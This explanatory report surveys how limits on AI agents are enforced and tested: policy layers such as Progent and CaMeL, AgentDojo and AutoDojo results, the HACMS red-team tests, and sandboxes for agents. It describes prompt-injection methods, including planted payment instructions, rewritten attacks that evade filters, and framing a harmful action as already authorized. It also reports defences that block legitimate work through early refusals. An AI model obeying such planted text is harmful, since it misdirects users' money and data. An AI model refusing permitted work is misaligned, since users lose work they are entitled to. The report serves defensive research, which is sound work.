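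### Rules for machines that move

Limits on motion seem well suited to this theory. A machine's envelope is the set of bounds it must stay within, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force and a region that the tip of an arm may not leave. Each bound is a safety property, and Schneider saw no obstacle to enforcing such rules in safety-critical machines. But a moving arm can't stop instantly, so the enforcement layer has to act before the arm reaches the bound.

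Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex for this problem in the 1990s. It has two controllers and a switch. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, runs the machine most of the time. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. In every cycle, the switch checks whether the machine would still be in one of those states after one more cycle under the complex controller. If not, the simple controller takes over.

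Suppose a learned planner moves an arm at up to 2 metres per second, and the arm must not hit a wall. The simple controller only brakes, slowing the arm by 10 metres per second every second, and the switch runs every 20 milliseconds. From top speed, braking takes

2² / (2 × 10) = 0.2 m,

and the arm can travel another 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 m before the next check. The simple controller must therefore take over when an arm at top speed comes within 0.24 m of the wall. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its movements, so a better planner can replace the old one without a new proof.

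The arm's stopping distance depends on its load. If the arm picks up a box that doubles the moving mass and the brakes exert the same force, the arm slows down half as fast and needs 0.4 m to stop. A switch set at 0.24 m would act too late. Engineers can assume the heaviest permitted load, which makes the arm brake earlier than necessary when it carries nothing, or add a sensor that weighs the box.

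Other kinds of context are harder to measure. A robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second is dangerous if it holds a knife, even though that speed is gentle when it holds a sponge. A force that is harmless to a forearm can injure an eye. Stopping isn't always safe either, because an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. In a chemical plant, opening a valve halfway may be routine on most days but cause a spill when the tank below is full.

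A level sensor solves the problem with the tank, because the rule can then require the valve to stay shut above a certain level. For the knife, the layer needs data on what the arm is holding. A camera with a learned classifier could often identify the object, but the limit would then depend on a learned model. An electronic tag on each tool would be more reliable, as long as the arm can pick up only tagged objects. Otherwise the safe choice is to treat every object as a knife, even though this slows the arm. The safety manual that Ihor Kuz describes in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts addresses part of this problem. It includes an instruction to protect the machine's stop function from faulty inputs and outputs, as well as from corrupted memory.

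### Who writes the rules and labels

People tend to leave cases out when they write rules. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Similarly, someone who caps the agent's bank transfers may forget that it can also set up a direct debit, or agree by email to a higher price that the company must then pay.

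The effect of an omission depends on the system's default. Progent and Cedar block a call if someone forgot to add its permission, and somebody soon complains. Microsoft's version of FIDES lets more through when a label is missing, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Labels also tend to be too coarse. A supplier database might hold account numbers that staff have confirmed by phone alongside notes that suppliers typed themselves. If a developer gives the whole database one label, that label will be wrong for either the account numbers or the notes. A model could label each entry, but it would have to read the entries, including any hostile note written to look as if staff had confirmed it by phone.

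A model can write a new policy for every request, which people can't do. *APEX* turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted, and nothing the agent reads later can change that contract. The contract lists the permitted effects and where each argument must come from. For a request to pay Harbour Paper's invoice, the contract might require the amount to come from the invoice and the account number from the supplier list. Before a payment, the system tries to reconstruct each argument from the recorded results of earlier tool calls, and refuses the payment if it can't.

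The guarantee assumes that the contract matches what the user meant. The user's request doesn't specify where the account number should come from. If the model decides that it should come from the invoice, the system will accept an attacker's number printed there, even though every check worked correctly. When several values fit the contract, for example because a supplier has sent two invoices, *APEX* uses code to limit the candidates but also assumes that a model will choose correctly among them.

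Narisetty and colleagues object that having a model write the policy makes it harder to meet Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the whole check. A company can review one set of rules carefully, but not a new contract for each of a thousand requests a day. Moon and Varshney's pipeline produced a rule that protected nothing yet passed the pipeline's automatic checks, so those checks can't fully replace human review.

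Schneider's theory suggests letting a model tighten rules that people have written, but leaving a person to decide whether to loosen them. Forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, so if the model makes a mistake while tightening a rule, the agent gets less done but the original limits still hold. Loosening a rule can break those limits. Progent's solver makes this distinction when it accepts narrower policies automatically.

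This works better for payments than for machines, because a late payment is usually a nuisance, whereas a plant may need a cooling valve to open within a minute. A model that kept tightening the rules until nothing could open the valve would cause an accident without breaking a prohibition. Whoever writes the plant's rules therefore has to specify what must remain possible as well as what is forbidden.

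Schneider also recommends testing a rule by running it on sample scenarios. The owner of the invoice agent could run last year's payments through a new policy before enforcing it. This would quickly reveal rules that block ordinary work, but it would reveal a way of spending money that the policy fails to cover only if someone had used it that year.

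## How many attacks these systems stop, and how much work they let through

Researchers run agents in simulated workplaces to estimate how much legitimate work these systems block and how many attacks they miss. Many of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 tasks set in a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office with email and a calendar.

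### How AgentDojo keeps score

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the attacked version, the bill contains a planted instruction, such as a request to send money to another account. The standard instruction is written to look like an important message from the user. AgentDojo pairs every task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting, so the 16 banking tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count 949 cases in version 1.2.2, while Narisetty and colleagues report 629 for the benchmark, so two papers that report AgentDojo results may not have run the same attacks.

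When a run ends, a program inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes. The user succeeds if the agent completed the requested task, such as paying a bill, and the attacker succeeds if the agent carried out the planted instruction. Both can succeed in the same run. An agent that refuses to do anything stops every attack, so the attack success rate is not very informative without the share of user tasks the agent completed.

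### The first results, from 2025

Narisetty and colleagues collect figures that each system's designers published. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL finished 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments that companies use to bill for models. Since it also finished fewer tasks, each finished task cost about 3.1 times as much (2.8 × 84/77).

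Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

FIDES has no comparable overall figure. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, later tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. Agents using FIDES finished 0 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 79 to 87 per cent with no defence. The worst group of attacks succeeded more often against agents using FIDES than against undefended ones. FIDES mostly restricts what an agent can do, so this increase may come from how Li and colleagues adapted it to web tasks.

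### Three designs from 2026

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted instructions in five places, including the project's documentation and the output of its tests, and ran every combination three times with the model Qwen 3.5 Flash, for a total of 75 runs for each way of limiting the agent. With no limits, the agent carried out the planted action in 47 runs. A fixed list of forbidden operations only reduced this to 46, because the planted actions look ordinary in a software project. A policy written for the task but shared by all the sub-agents reduced it to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3. The model still attempted the action in 34 of the CapScope runs, so most of the improvement came from CapScope blocking it.

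CapScope repaired the bug in 68 runs, compared with 72 for the agent without limits. In two of its seven failures, the predicted permissions left out the right to edit the faulty code. In three others, the agent fixed the bug but ran out of time. The average run took 316 seconds, compared with 145 without limits, and in 27 runs the agent tried the planted action more than once. The comparison is fair because all four conditions used the same agents and tasks, but the tasks are tiny, and Bouras and colleagues didn't run any of the other published systems on them.

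Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all of AgentDojo, with one run per case. It reduced the attack success rate from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. In runs without attacks, it lowered the task completion rate by 3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. They also report that GPT-4o finished 78 per cent of tasks with AgentCap and 68 per cent with Progent. This comparison is unfair to Progent because they wrote AgentCap's policies beforehand, using the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a model had to write Progent's during each run. The owner of an invoice agent could also write policies beforehand because the job is always the same, but someone with a general assistant couldn't.

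Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap used an argument that no policy protected or a data field that nobody had labelled. An attacker who finds such a gap can probably use it every time until someone closes it, whereas an attack that relies on a model's mistake depends on luck.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models, and it had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded in 0 to 8 per cent of cases, depending on the model, against 48 to 100 per cent with no defence, and the agents finished almost as many tasks as before. Again, the researchers had prepared policies for each benchmark, and they tested the looser, unproved version of PACE. It is also uncertain how much PACE reduces the number of tasks agents finish. On the full version of a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, the share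 of tasks one model finished fell by only 3 points, but in a separate study on a subset of cases, it fell from 67 to 33 per cent.

### Attackers who adapt

The results described so far all come from attacks that were not tailored to the defence being tested. A filter can do well on such a test by learning to recognise the standard instruction. Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences that work inside the model or on its input, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who knew each defence and adapted to it beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

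In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) show how this happens with software that rewrites the planted text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. One of the filters they tested, PIGuard, deletes sentences that look like injected instructions. It stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of the rewritten ones succeeded. In one case the new text was a bill that listed the attacker's account number for payment, so it contained nothing that read as an instruction.

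A rule about which accounts the agent may pay doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so it should be harder to defeat. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the policies, and ran eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, repeating each task three times. On average, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8 per cent of cases with no defence and 4.2 per cent with Progent. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, the model that updates its policy. The planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized. This attack succeeded in 2.6 per cent of cases.

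This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tried a single template, and they suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They didn't try attacks that use only the tools Progent had already allowed. In the office setting no attack succeeded even without a defence, which pulls all three averages down. For the bank and Slack alone they are about 39, 6 and 4 per cent. Progent also had a high price in this test. The agent finished 27 per cent of its tasks under the standard attack, compared with 45 per cent without Progent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. (Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.)

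*AutoDojo* is a broader test, with five models and 389 cases from AgentDojo. Each cell of the table shows the share of tasks the agent finished when nobody attacked it, followed by the share of rewritten attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% / 52% | 63% / 7.7% | 26% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% / 8.7% | 74% / 1.5% | 53% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% / 35% | 58% / 3.6% | 28% / 0.3% |
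| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% / 17% | 79% / 4.6% | 39% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% / 1.8% | 63% / 0.5% | 40% / 0.5% |

Both systems resisted attacks far better than the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. But these attack figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Ma and colleagues didn't let their software reuse the standard instruction, which sometimes worked better than any new one, and a richer attacker could run more than six rounds.

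CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points here, compared with 7 in 2025, probably because these smaller models are worse than o3 at writing a whole program in advance. Its security is also in dispute. Li and colleagues found that the most effective group of attacks on AgentDojo got past CaMeL up to 36 per cent of the time, but they used different models and attacks, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

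PACE has had only a small adaptive test, on 30 AgentDojo cases. A search for better attacks succeeded 21 times against the undefended agent and never against PACE. With so few cases, the true attack success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11 per cent.

*AutoDojo* also shows that attacks can succeed more often when the user's request is vaguer. The standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 43 per cent of the time when the user spelled out the action and all its details. The rate rose to 64 per cent when the agent had to read a detail such as the amount from a document, as with "Pay today's invoices", and to 88 per cent when it had to take the action itself from a document. Progent mostly removed this difference, often because its policy for a vague request allowed only tools that read data. One exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, where five of the 24 attacks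 on the vaguest requests still succeeded.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates the performance of systems that fix a plan or a policy at the start. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. The benchmark also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores all third-party instructions lowers its score only a little. In real work an agent often has to follow such instructions, such as one on a checkout page to log in first.

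They therefore wrote 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and includes a helpful instruction that the agent needs. CaMeL finished none of them with any of the four main models. Progent finished between 3 and 25 per cent, while undefended agents finished between 10 and 60 per cent. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and under 2 per cent succeeded against Progent, but an agent that did nothing would also stop every attack.

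These results are poor partly because the researchers, finding that the agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, told them to finish without asking. CaMeL and Progent can both refer a blocked action to a person, and they would presumably have finished more tasks if someone had been there to answer. CaMeL also needs policies written for each setting, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out when they used these tasks.

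Results from ROPE, a newer system from the group behind *AutoDojo*, suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. ROPE tracks the origin of only the arguments that matter in a tool call and lets the agent plan as it goes. GPT-4o-mini finished 47 per cent of the *AgentDyn* tasks without ROPE and 43 per cent with it, and fewer than 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell further, from 37 to 25 per cent. ROPE's designers ran this test themselves. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 11 per cent of the rewritten attacks still got through when GPT-4o-mini ran with ROPE.

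Some attacks corrupt an agent's reasoning without changing which tool it calls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested tasks in which the agent must pick the smallest of several values, or act only if a document reports a certain fact. Progent stopped nearly all attempts to make the agent call a different tool, but it did little against false facts that led the agent to make a permitted call for the wrong reason. An invoice agent that compares quotes would be vulnerable to such false facts. With Progent, the agent also finished fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. Its runs were about a fifth shorter than those of the undefended agent, which the researchers attribute to early refusals, so a short running time can be a sign that an agent stopped before finishing its task.

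### What people do with a limit that gets in the way

When a rule can't settle a case, most of these systems ask a person. Claude Code originally asked before every command, file change and network connection, and users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts. Within weeks Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people give each prompt less attention as they see more of them.

Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and change the ones in the project folder, but has no network access unless someone grants it. The number of permission prompts fell by 84 per cent, so a hard limit can save people work. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

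A limit that blocks too much creates work for staff. Suppose the invoice agent receives 1,000 invoices a month, and a stricter enforcement layer lowers the share it completes from 84 to 77 per cent, as CaMeL did in 2025. Staff then have to pay 70 more invoices by hand every month. They notice this extra work but not the failed attacks. The manager can get rid of the work in a minute by adding a broad permission, approving everything automatically or turning the layer off.

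Developers have loosened their own designs for reasons like these. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was useless whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only the code that the agent executes inside the machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved locally installed tools out, partly because updates to the machine kept breaking them.

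Similarly, PACE's check for untrusted influence, used alone, cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent finished from 77 to 14 per cent. A looser version lets the capability check override it. This raised the share to 67 per cent, but part of what Li and colleagues had proved no longer holds for that version.

These cases show how designers make trade-offs, but not how often ordinary owners switch a limit off. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval are the closest evidence, but they cover approval prompts, and a user can approve every prompt while leaving the sandbox on. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences they surveyed depend on a person to write rules or grant permissions. They list how willing and able users are to do this as an open problem.

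## How capability systems and separation kernels have fared outside AI

Engineers have been designing capability systems since the 1960s and separation kernels since about 1980. Most capability systems failed as products, though some newer software uses parts of their design. Separation kernels found buyers in aviation and defence. Professional attackers with access to the source code of one such kernel have spent weeks trying to break out of it.

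### Machines built around capabilities

Levy (1984), in *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, traces capability computers from the British Plessey 250, the first sold commercially, to IBM's System/38 and Intel's iAPX 432. Each had to prevent programs from forging a capability by writing the right bits into memory. Most kept capabilities in separate areas that ordinary programs couldn't write to. The System/38 let programs mix capabilities with data, and gave each 32-bit word a tag bit that showed whether it belonged to a capability. Only the processor's microcode could access the tags.

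Intel went furthest with the iAPX 432, on which programs could use objects only through capabilities and the operating system had no privileges beyond the capabilities it held. Every procedure call set up a new environment containing only what that procedure could use. According to the chapter *The Intel iAPX 432*, a call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes and a little under 100 on a later version. Universities and customers had just over 100 systems by 1983. *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (2023) adds that the 432 arrived years late and ran much slower than the 8086, which Intel had designed as a stopgap.

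The Intel 432 gave capabilities a reputation for being slow. Robert Colwell, who analysed the machine for a 1985 thesis, thought they didn't deserve it. According to Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, which summarises findings by Colwell and others, the machine lost 25 to 35 per cent of its throughput to a weak compiler and another 5 to 10 per cent to its instruction set, neither of which had anything to do with capabilities. But even with these faults corrected and better hardware, the researchers expected the 432's style of object orientation to make it two to three times slower. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) describes a hobbyist's new benchmark, which also suggests that the machine's bad reputation was only partly fair.

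*Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's book, warns that slow calls can push programmers towards a style the designers didn't intend, presumably one with fewer compartments and more authority in each. This is much less of a problem for AI agents. AgentCap's check takes under 0.2 milliseconds, and a model usually needs seconds to choose its next action, so developers have no performance reason to merge the payment tool with the mail tool.

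Other faults of the early machines would matter more to an agent's owner. Only the System/38 let an owner revoke a capability after granting it, and on most of the others it was hard to find out who had access to an object. Levy considered it an open question whether anyone could build a secure system from capabilities.

### KeyKOS and EROS

Tymshare, the company whose compiler overwrote its billing file, began work in 1975 on a capability operating system that Hardy helped design. The company wanted accurate billing, service around the clock, and enough security for customers who distrusted one another to share a machine. The system, KeyKOS, went into production in January 1983. It saved the state of every program every few minutes, so programs could resume where they had stopped after a power cut. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that several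 machines ran for more than three years with no interruptions except pauses of this kind. At a trade show in 1990, the developers pulled the plug whenever a visitor asked, and the screen looked as it had before within 30 seconds of the power returning.

These are the developers' own reports, but they are good evidence that a capability system can do commercial work reliably. KeyKOS still didn't spread. Bomberger and colleagues admit that its way of storing data demanded "a fundamental shift in perspective" from developers, and customers already had software for other systems. KeyKOS could run Unix on top of its kernel, which protected other customers from the Unix programs. But those programs still opened files by name with their user's permissions, so the kernel didn't protect that user's own files.

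Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote the KeyKOS paper and later *Capability Myths Demolished*, led a successor called EROS, which remained a research system. His slides list problems that were still open, including how to spread a capability system securely across several machines, let several parties administer it, and keep it compatible with existing software. A company whose agent uses tools from many suppliers faces all three of these problems.

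### Capabilities inside other systems

Later designers either added capabilities to systems that people already used or started afresh where few old programs stood in the way.

| System | What it enforces | Who has used it | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | A program that enters "capability mode" can't open files by name, only through descriptors it holds | FreeBSD, for some of its system tools | Developers can convert one program at a time, but each needs changes, and Linux did not adopt it |
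| Fuchsia | Each component starts with only the references it receives | Google, on its Nest Hub smart displays | Google controlled both the device and its software, but kept Android on phones |
| WebAssembly's system interface | A module can reach only the folders and functions its host supplies | Cloud platforms and programs that run plug-ins | It suits small new modules better than large old programs |
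| CHERI | The processor gives each pointer bounds, permissions and a tag that ordinary writes clear | Researchers at Cambridge and SRI, and Arm on a prototype board | It stops many memory errors, but needs new processors and recompiled software |
| Hardened JavaScript | Code in a compartment can use only harmless built-ins and what the compartment's creator supplies | MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that runs other people's extensions | It works on existing JavaScript engines, but breaks code that alters built-in objects |

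CHERI's tags revive the System/38's method with more detailed limits on each pointer. The speed of a capability system depends heavily on its design. *It's Time For Secure Operating Systems* (Heiser, 2025) cites measurements of a round-trip message between two programs on an Intel processor, which took 986 cycles on seL4 and 8,157 on Zircon, Fuchsia's kernel. Both kernels use capabilities, and the hardware accounted for 790 cycles in each case.

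Hardened JavaScript and WebAssembly's interface suit a harness that runs model-written scripts, because the scripts are new and there is no old code to keep working. A shell tool is a harder case because people give an agent a shell so that it can run existing programs.

### Certified and uncertified kernels

In September 2008 a US government scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel that Green Hills Software sells for military aircraft. The kernel met the sixth of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, plus some extra requirements. The evaluation required formal methods and attack tests as well as documents. The certificate covered one version of the kernel on one PowerPC board, so it was as specific as seL4's list of verified configurations.

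Heiser argues that small kernels reduce the number of flaws but don't eliminate them, and points to critical vulnerabilities in the commercial systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. Heiser cites only a general catalogue of vulnerabilities, not particular flaws. INTEGRITY is a family of products, so this doesn't show that anyone broke the version certified in 2008. Still, a builder who relies on a certificate needs to check that it covers the exact kernel and board in the machine.

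Buyers have not insisted on proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Nils Brand of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE says QNX is in more than 275 million cars, far more than seL4 can have reached. Carmakers presumably also care about drivers, tools and support.

### The HACMS tests

The most demanding public test of a separation kernel came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed the programme, describe its work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

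DARPA hired a red team, professionals who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and first gave them six weeks with the original vehicles, including their documents and source code. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They broke into the helicopter's software within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

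The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved that the software would discard any command that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, and failed. This was a success for careful programming and proof, but it didn't test a separation kernel, which the quadcopter wasn't using yet.

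seL4 came in during the next phase, on a second computer that the researchers added to the quadcopter. One partition contained the security-critical code, including everything that handled messages from the ground. Another ran Linux with unverified camera software. The red team received root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there with an administrator's rights. After six weeks it had neither escaped nor disturbed the flight. In one test it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, and destroyed the camera application without affecting anything the vehicle needed to fly.

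*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers changed the helicopter in stages. They first put all the mission computer's software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. That added no security by itself, because an intruder would still find everything in the same place. They then split the software into several partitions, and finally rewrote the code for commands and encryption as small separate components. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine. If attackers took it over, the worst they could do was send false data to the mission management component, which checked its input.

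In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, with attack software on board. A virus on a USB stick, plugged in during maintenance, tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. Rogue camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that a safety pilot was aboard in case something went wrong, while DARPA's *HACMS* reports two test pilots.

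By the end of the programme both aircraft also had a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The researchers proved that the helicopter's geofence was functionally correct, and they relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering.

The tests had limits that the researchers set out openly:

- The red team couldn't touch the quadcopter or attack its hardware, and the programme assumed that all hardware was correct.
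- Attackers can always jam a radio link or flood it with messages, so the researchers promised only that the aircraft would respond sensibly.
- The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.
- An authorised operator could give any order, including one to crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues had no straightforward defence against someone who stole an operator's identity.

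In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported no isolation failures in the verified components it assessed. According to Heiser, hackers at DEF CON in 2021 also failed to break into the quadcopter, though a conference challenge is much weaker evidence than the red team's six weeks of paid work.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a system has no flaws. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor, so its kernel contained the cache bug that seL4's developers fixed in 2026. The computer's partitions probably lacked the memory rights needed to trigger the bug. If so, the division of rights protected the quadcopter from a flaw that nobody knew about.

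### Where seL4 runs now

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60. Heiser also lists national security systems and an air-to-ground communication device. The 2025 slides include a secure communication device that several countries' forces use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre began studying seL4 in 2016, and the summit abstracts describe ten years of its projects, including products for real use.

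Other projects in the abstracts are at an earlier stage. ABB has evaluated seL4 for equipment that protects power and transport networks. Another company has put it on a small robot that police and soldiers throw into buildings to look around. A third is adding it to the software of US Army ground vehicles, where an attacker could otherwise use a single flaw in Linux to crash the vehicle.

These uses show that seL4 can meet practical demands, but the builders had a lot of help. Heiser writes that most successful deployments involved close work with seL4's creators or came from companies that had hired several graduates of the creators' university. Builders have to supply everything the small kernel leaves out, and designing a good system this way takes expertise that few people have. Heiser calls this "clearly inhibiting" to seL4's uptake, and according to the slides, even the creators' own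 group produced some poor designs.

Heiser believes that newer operating systems built on seL4 have largely removed this barrier. One of them, LionsOS, which his group develops, consists of small parts that a designer can combine without handling capabilities directly. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network device in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. That is encouraging, but Heiser has a stake in LionsOS, and designers still have to judge where to draw the boundaries.

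In the summit abstracts, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells another of these systems, blames the field itself for most of the remaining obstacles, citing promises that researchers couldn't keep, tools that are painful to use, and a tendency to keep work in the laboratory. A panel description adds a deadlock over certification. Authorities won't require formal verification until the tools and services mature, companies won't invest in them without a market, and the market won't develop until authorities require verification.

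A European standard may ease this deadlock. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for products with software. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply. The draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, originally didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. June Andronick submitted three additions, on functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafters accepted all three. The additions list formal verification among the standard's measures for reducing risk, but don't require manufacturers to verify their kernels. The standard isn't final, and Andronick's company sells proofs of these properties.

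### From aircraft to agents

In the HACMS result most useful for agents, the red team had root access to the Linux partition. This gave it complete control there, which is the worst a hostile model could achieve in a partition of its own.

Running an agent in a virtual machine can have the same limit as Boeing's first step. If the invoice agent shares a virtual machine with the bank login and the supplier list, the virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but not the money in the bank account. To protect the money, the owner has to move the login and the list out, as Boeing did with its command and encryption code.

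But the camera software had no authority over the flight. An invoice agent has to be able to pay, so it is more like the authorised operator, whose orders the HACMS researchers decided not to question. For a component with authority, the geofence is the better model, since it limits where the aircraft may go regardless of who chose the route. It works because the aircraft's position can be measured. The payment caps can work the same way, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether an invoice is fraudulent.

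The aircraft also had a small set of functions that engineers knew in advance. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that "returns will diminish" if a system's architecture changes while it runs, or if its security depends on too many large trusted components. LionsOS is limited to systems whose parts and connections stay fixed. Office agents constantly gain new tools, start sub-agents and connect to new services. The owner of the invoice agent could still keep the payment software in partitions that never change and confine everything else to a partition that does.

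In the summit abstracts, Guangtao Zhu describes Carrels, a prototype that makes seL4 more flexible by letting a running system start, stop and move isolated programs. Zhu calls seL4's use on large servers with changing workloads "underexplored", and most office agents run on such servers.

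## How boundaries around AI agents have fared in 2025 and 2026

Most companies confine their agents with Linux, network filters, virtual machines and containers. (A container is a group of programs with its own files and network settings that shares its host's kernel.) Several of these boundaries failed in 2026, and the companies published unusually detailed accounts. None of the boundaries they describe was an object-capability system or a verified kernel, so the failures show what such designs would have to improve on but don't test them.

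### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. Anthropic adds gVisor, a program that handles many of the container's requests itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. Code that escaped would threaten Anthropic and its other customers, but not the user's computer.

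Claude Code needs access to a developer's files and shell to be useful, so it runs on the developer's computer, in a sandbox built from macOS or Linux features. A more privileged program outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can therefore cause that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user or the product shares with it, and the user's passwords are kept outside it. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

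Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, so Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when the machine fails to start. The code Claude writes still runs inside the machine, under the same file and network limits, but a bug in the loop could now presumably do more damage.

The virtual machine also hides the agent from the security software that companies install on their computers. Administrators can export a log of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

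### Sandboxes built from Linux features

OpenShell is an open-source sandbox for agents, backed by NVIDIA, Red Hat, Google and others. Red Hat's AI platform includes it as a developer preview. OpenShell uses three features of the Linux kernel. Landlock limits which files a program can open, seccomp blocks dangerous requests to the kernel, and a network namespace gives the program its own restricted view of the network. A policy engine also checks web requests, so it can let an agent read from a site but not delete anything there.

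Every OpenShell sandbox starts with no outside access. When OpenShell blocks a connection, it reports the missing rule to the agent. The agent can propose that rule, and a developer approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox. OpenShell can also approve low-risk proposals automatically after four checks, one of which tests whether the new rule would let a program use a password somewhere new. Progent's solver is stricter, because it automatically accepts only changes that allow nothing new.

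*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter design for agents that run many short commands. Starting a command takes about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, compared with about 300 in a Docker container. The kernel enforces every rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a program may write to. A supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. If neither can check an operation reliably, Sandlock refuses it.

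Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files without network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first stage passes to it. This resembles how Boeing's engineers divided the helicopter's software, but Sandlock runs on Linux instead of seL4.

Red Hat says a model can't negotiate with the kernel's limits. Persuasion can't remove them, but a flaw in the kernel still can. Wang and Zheng state that they trust the host kernel and leave its vulnerabilities out of scope.

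### A vendor's test of one layer and two

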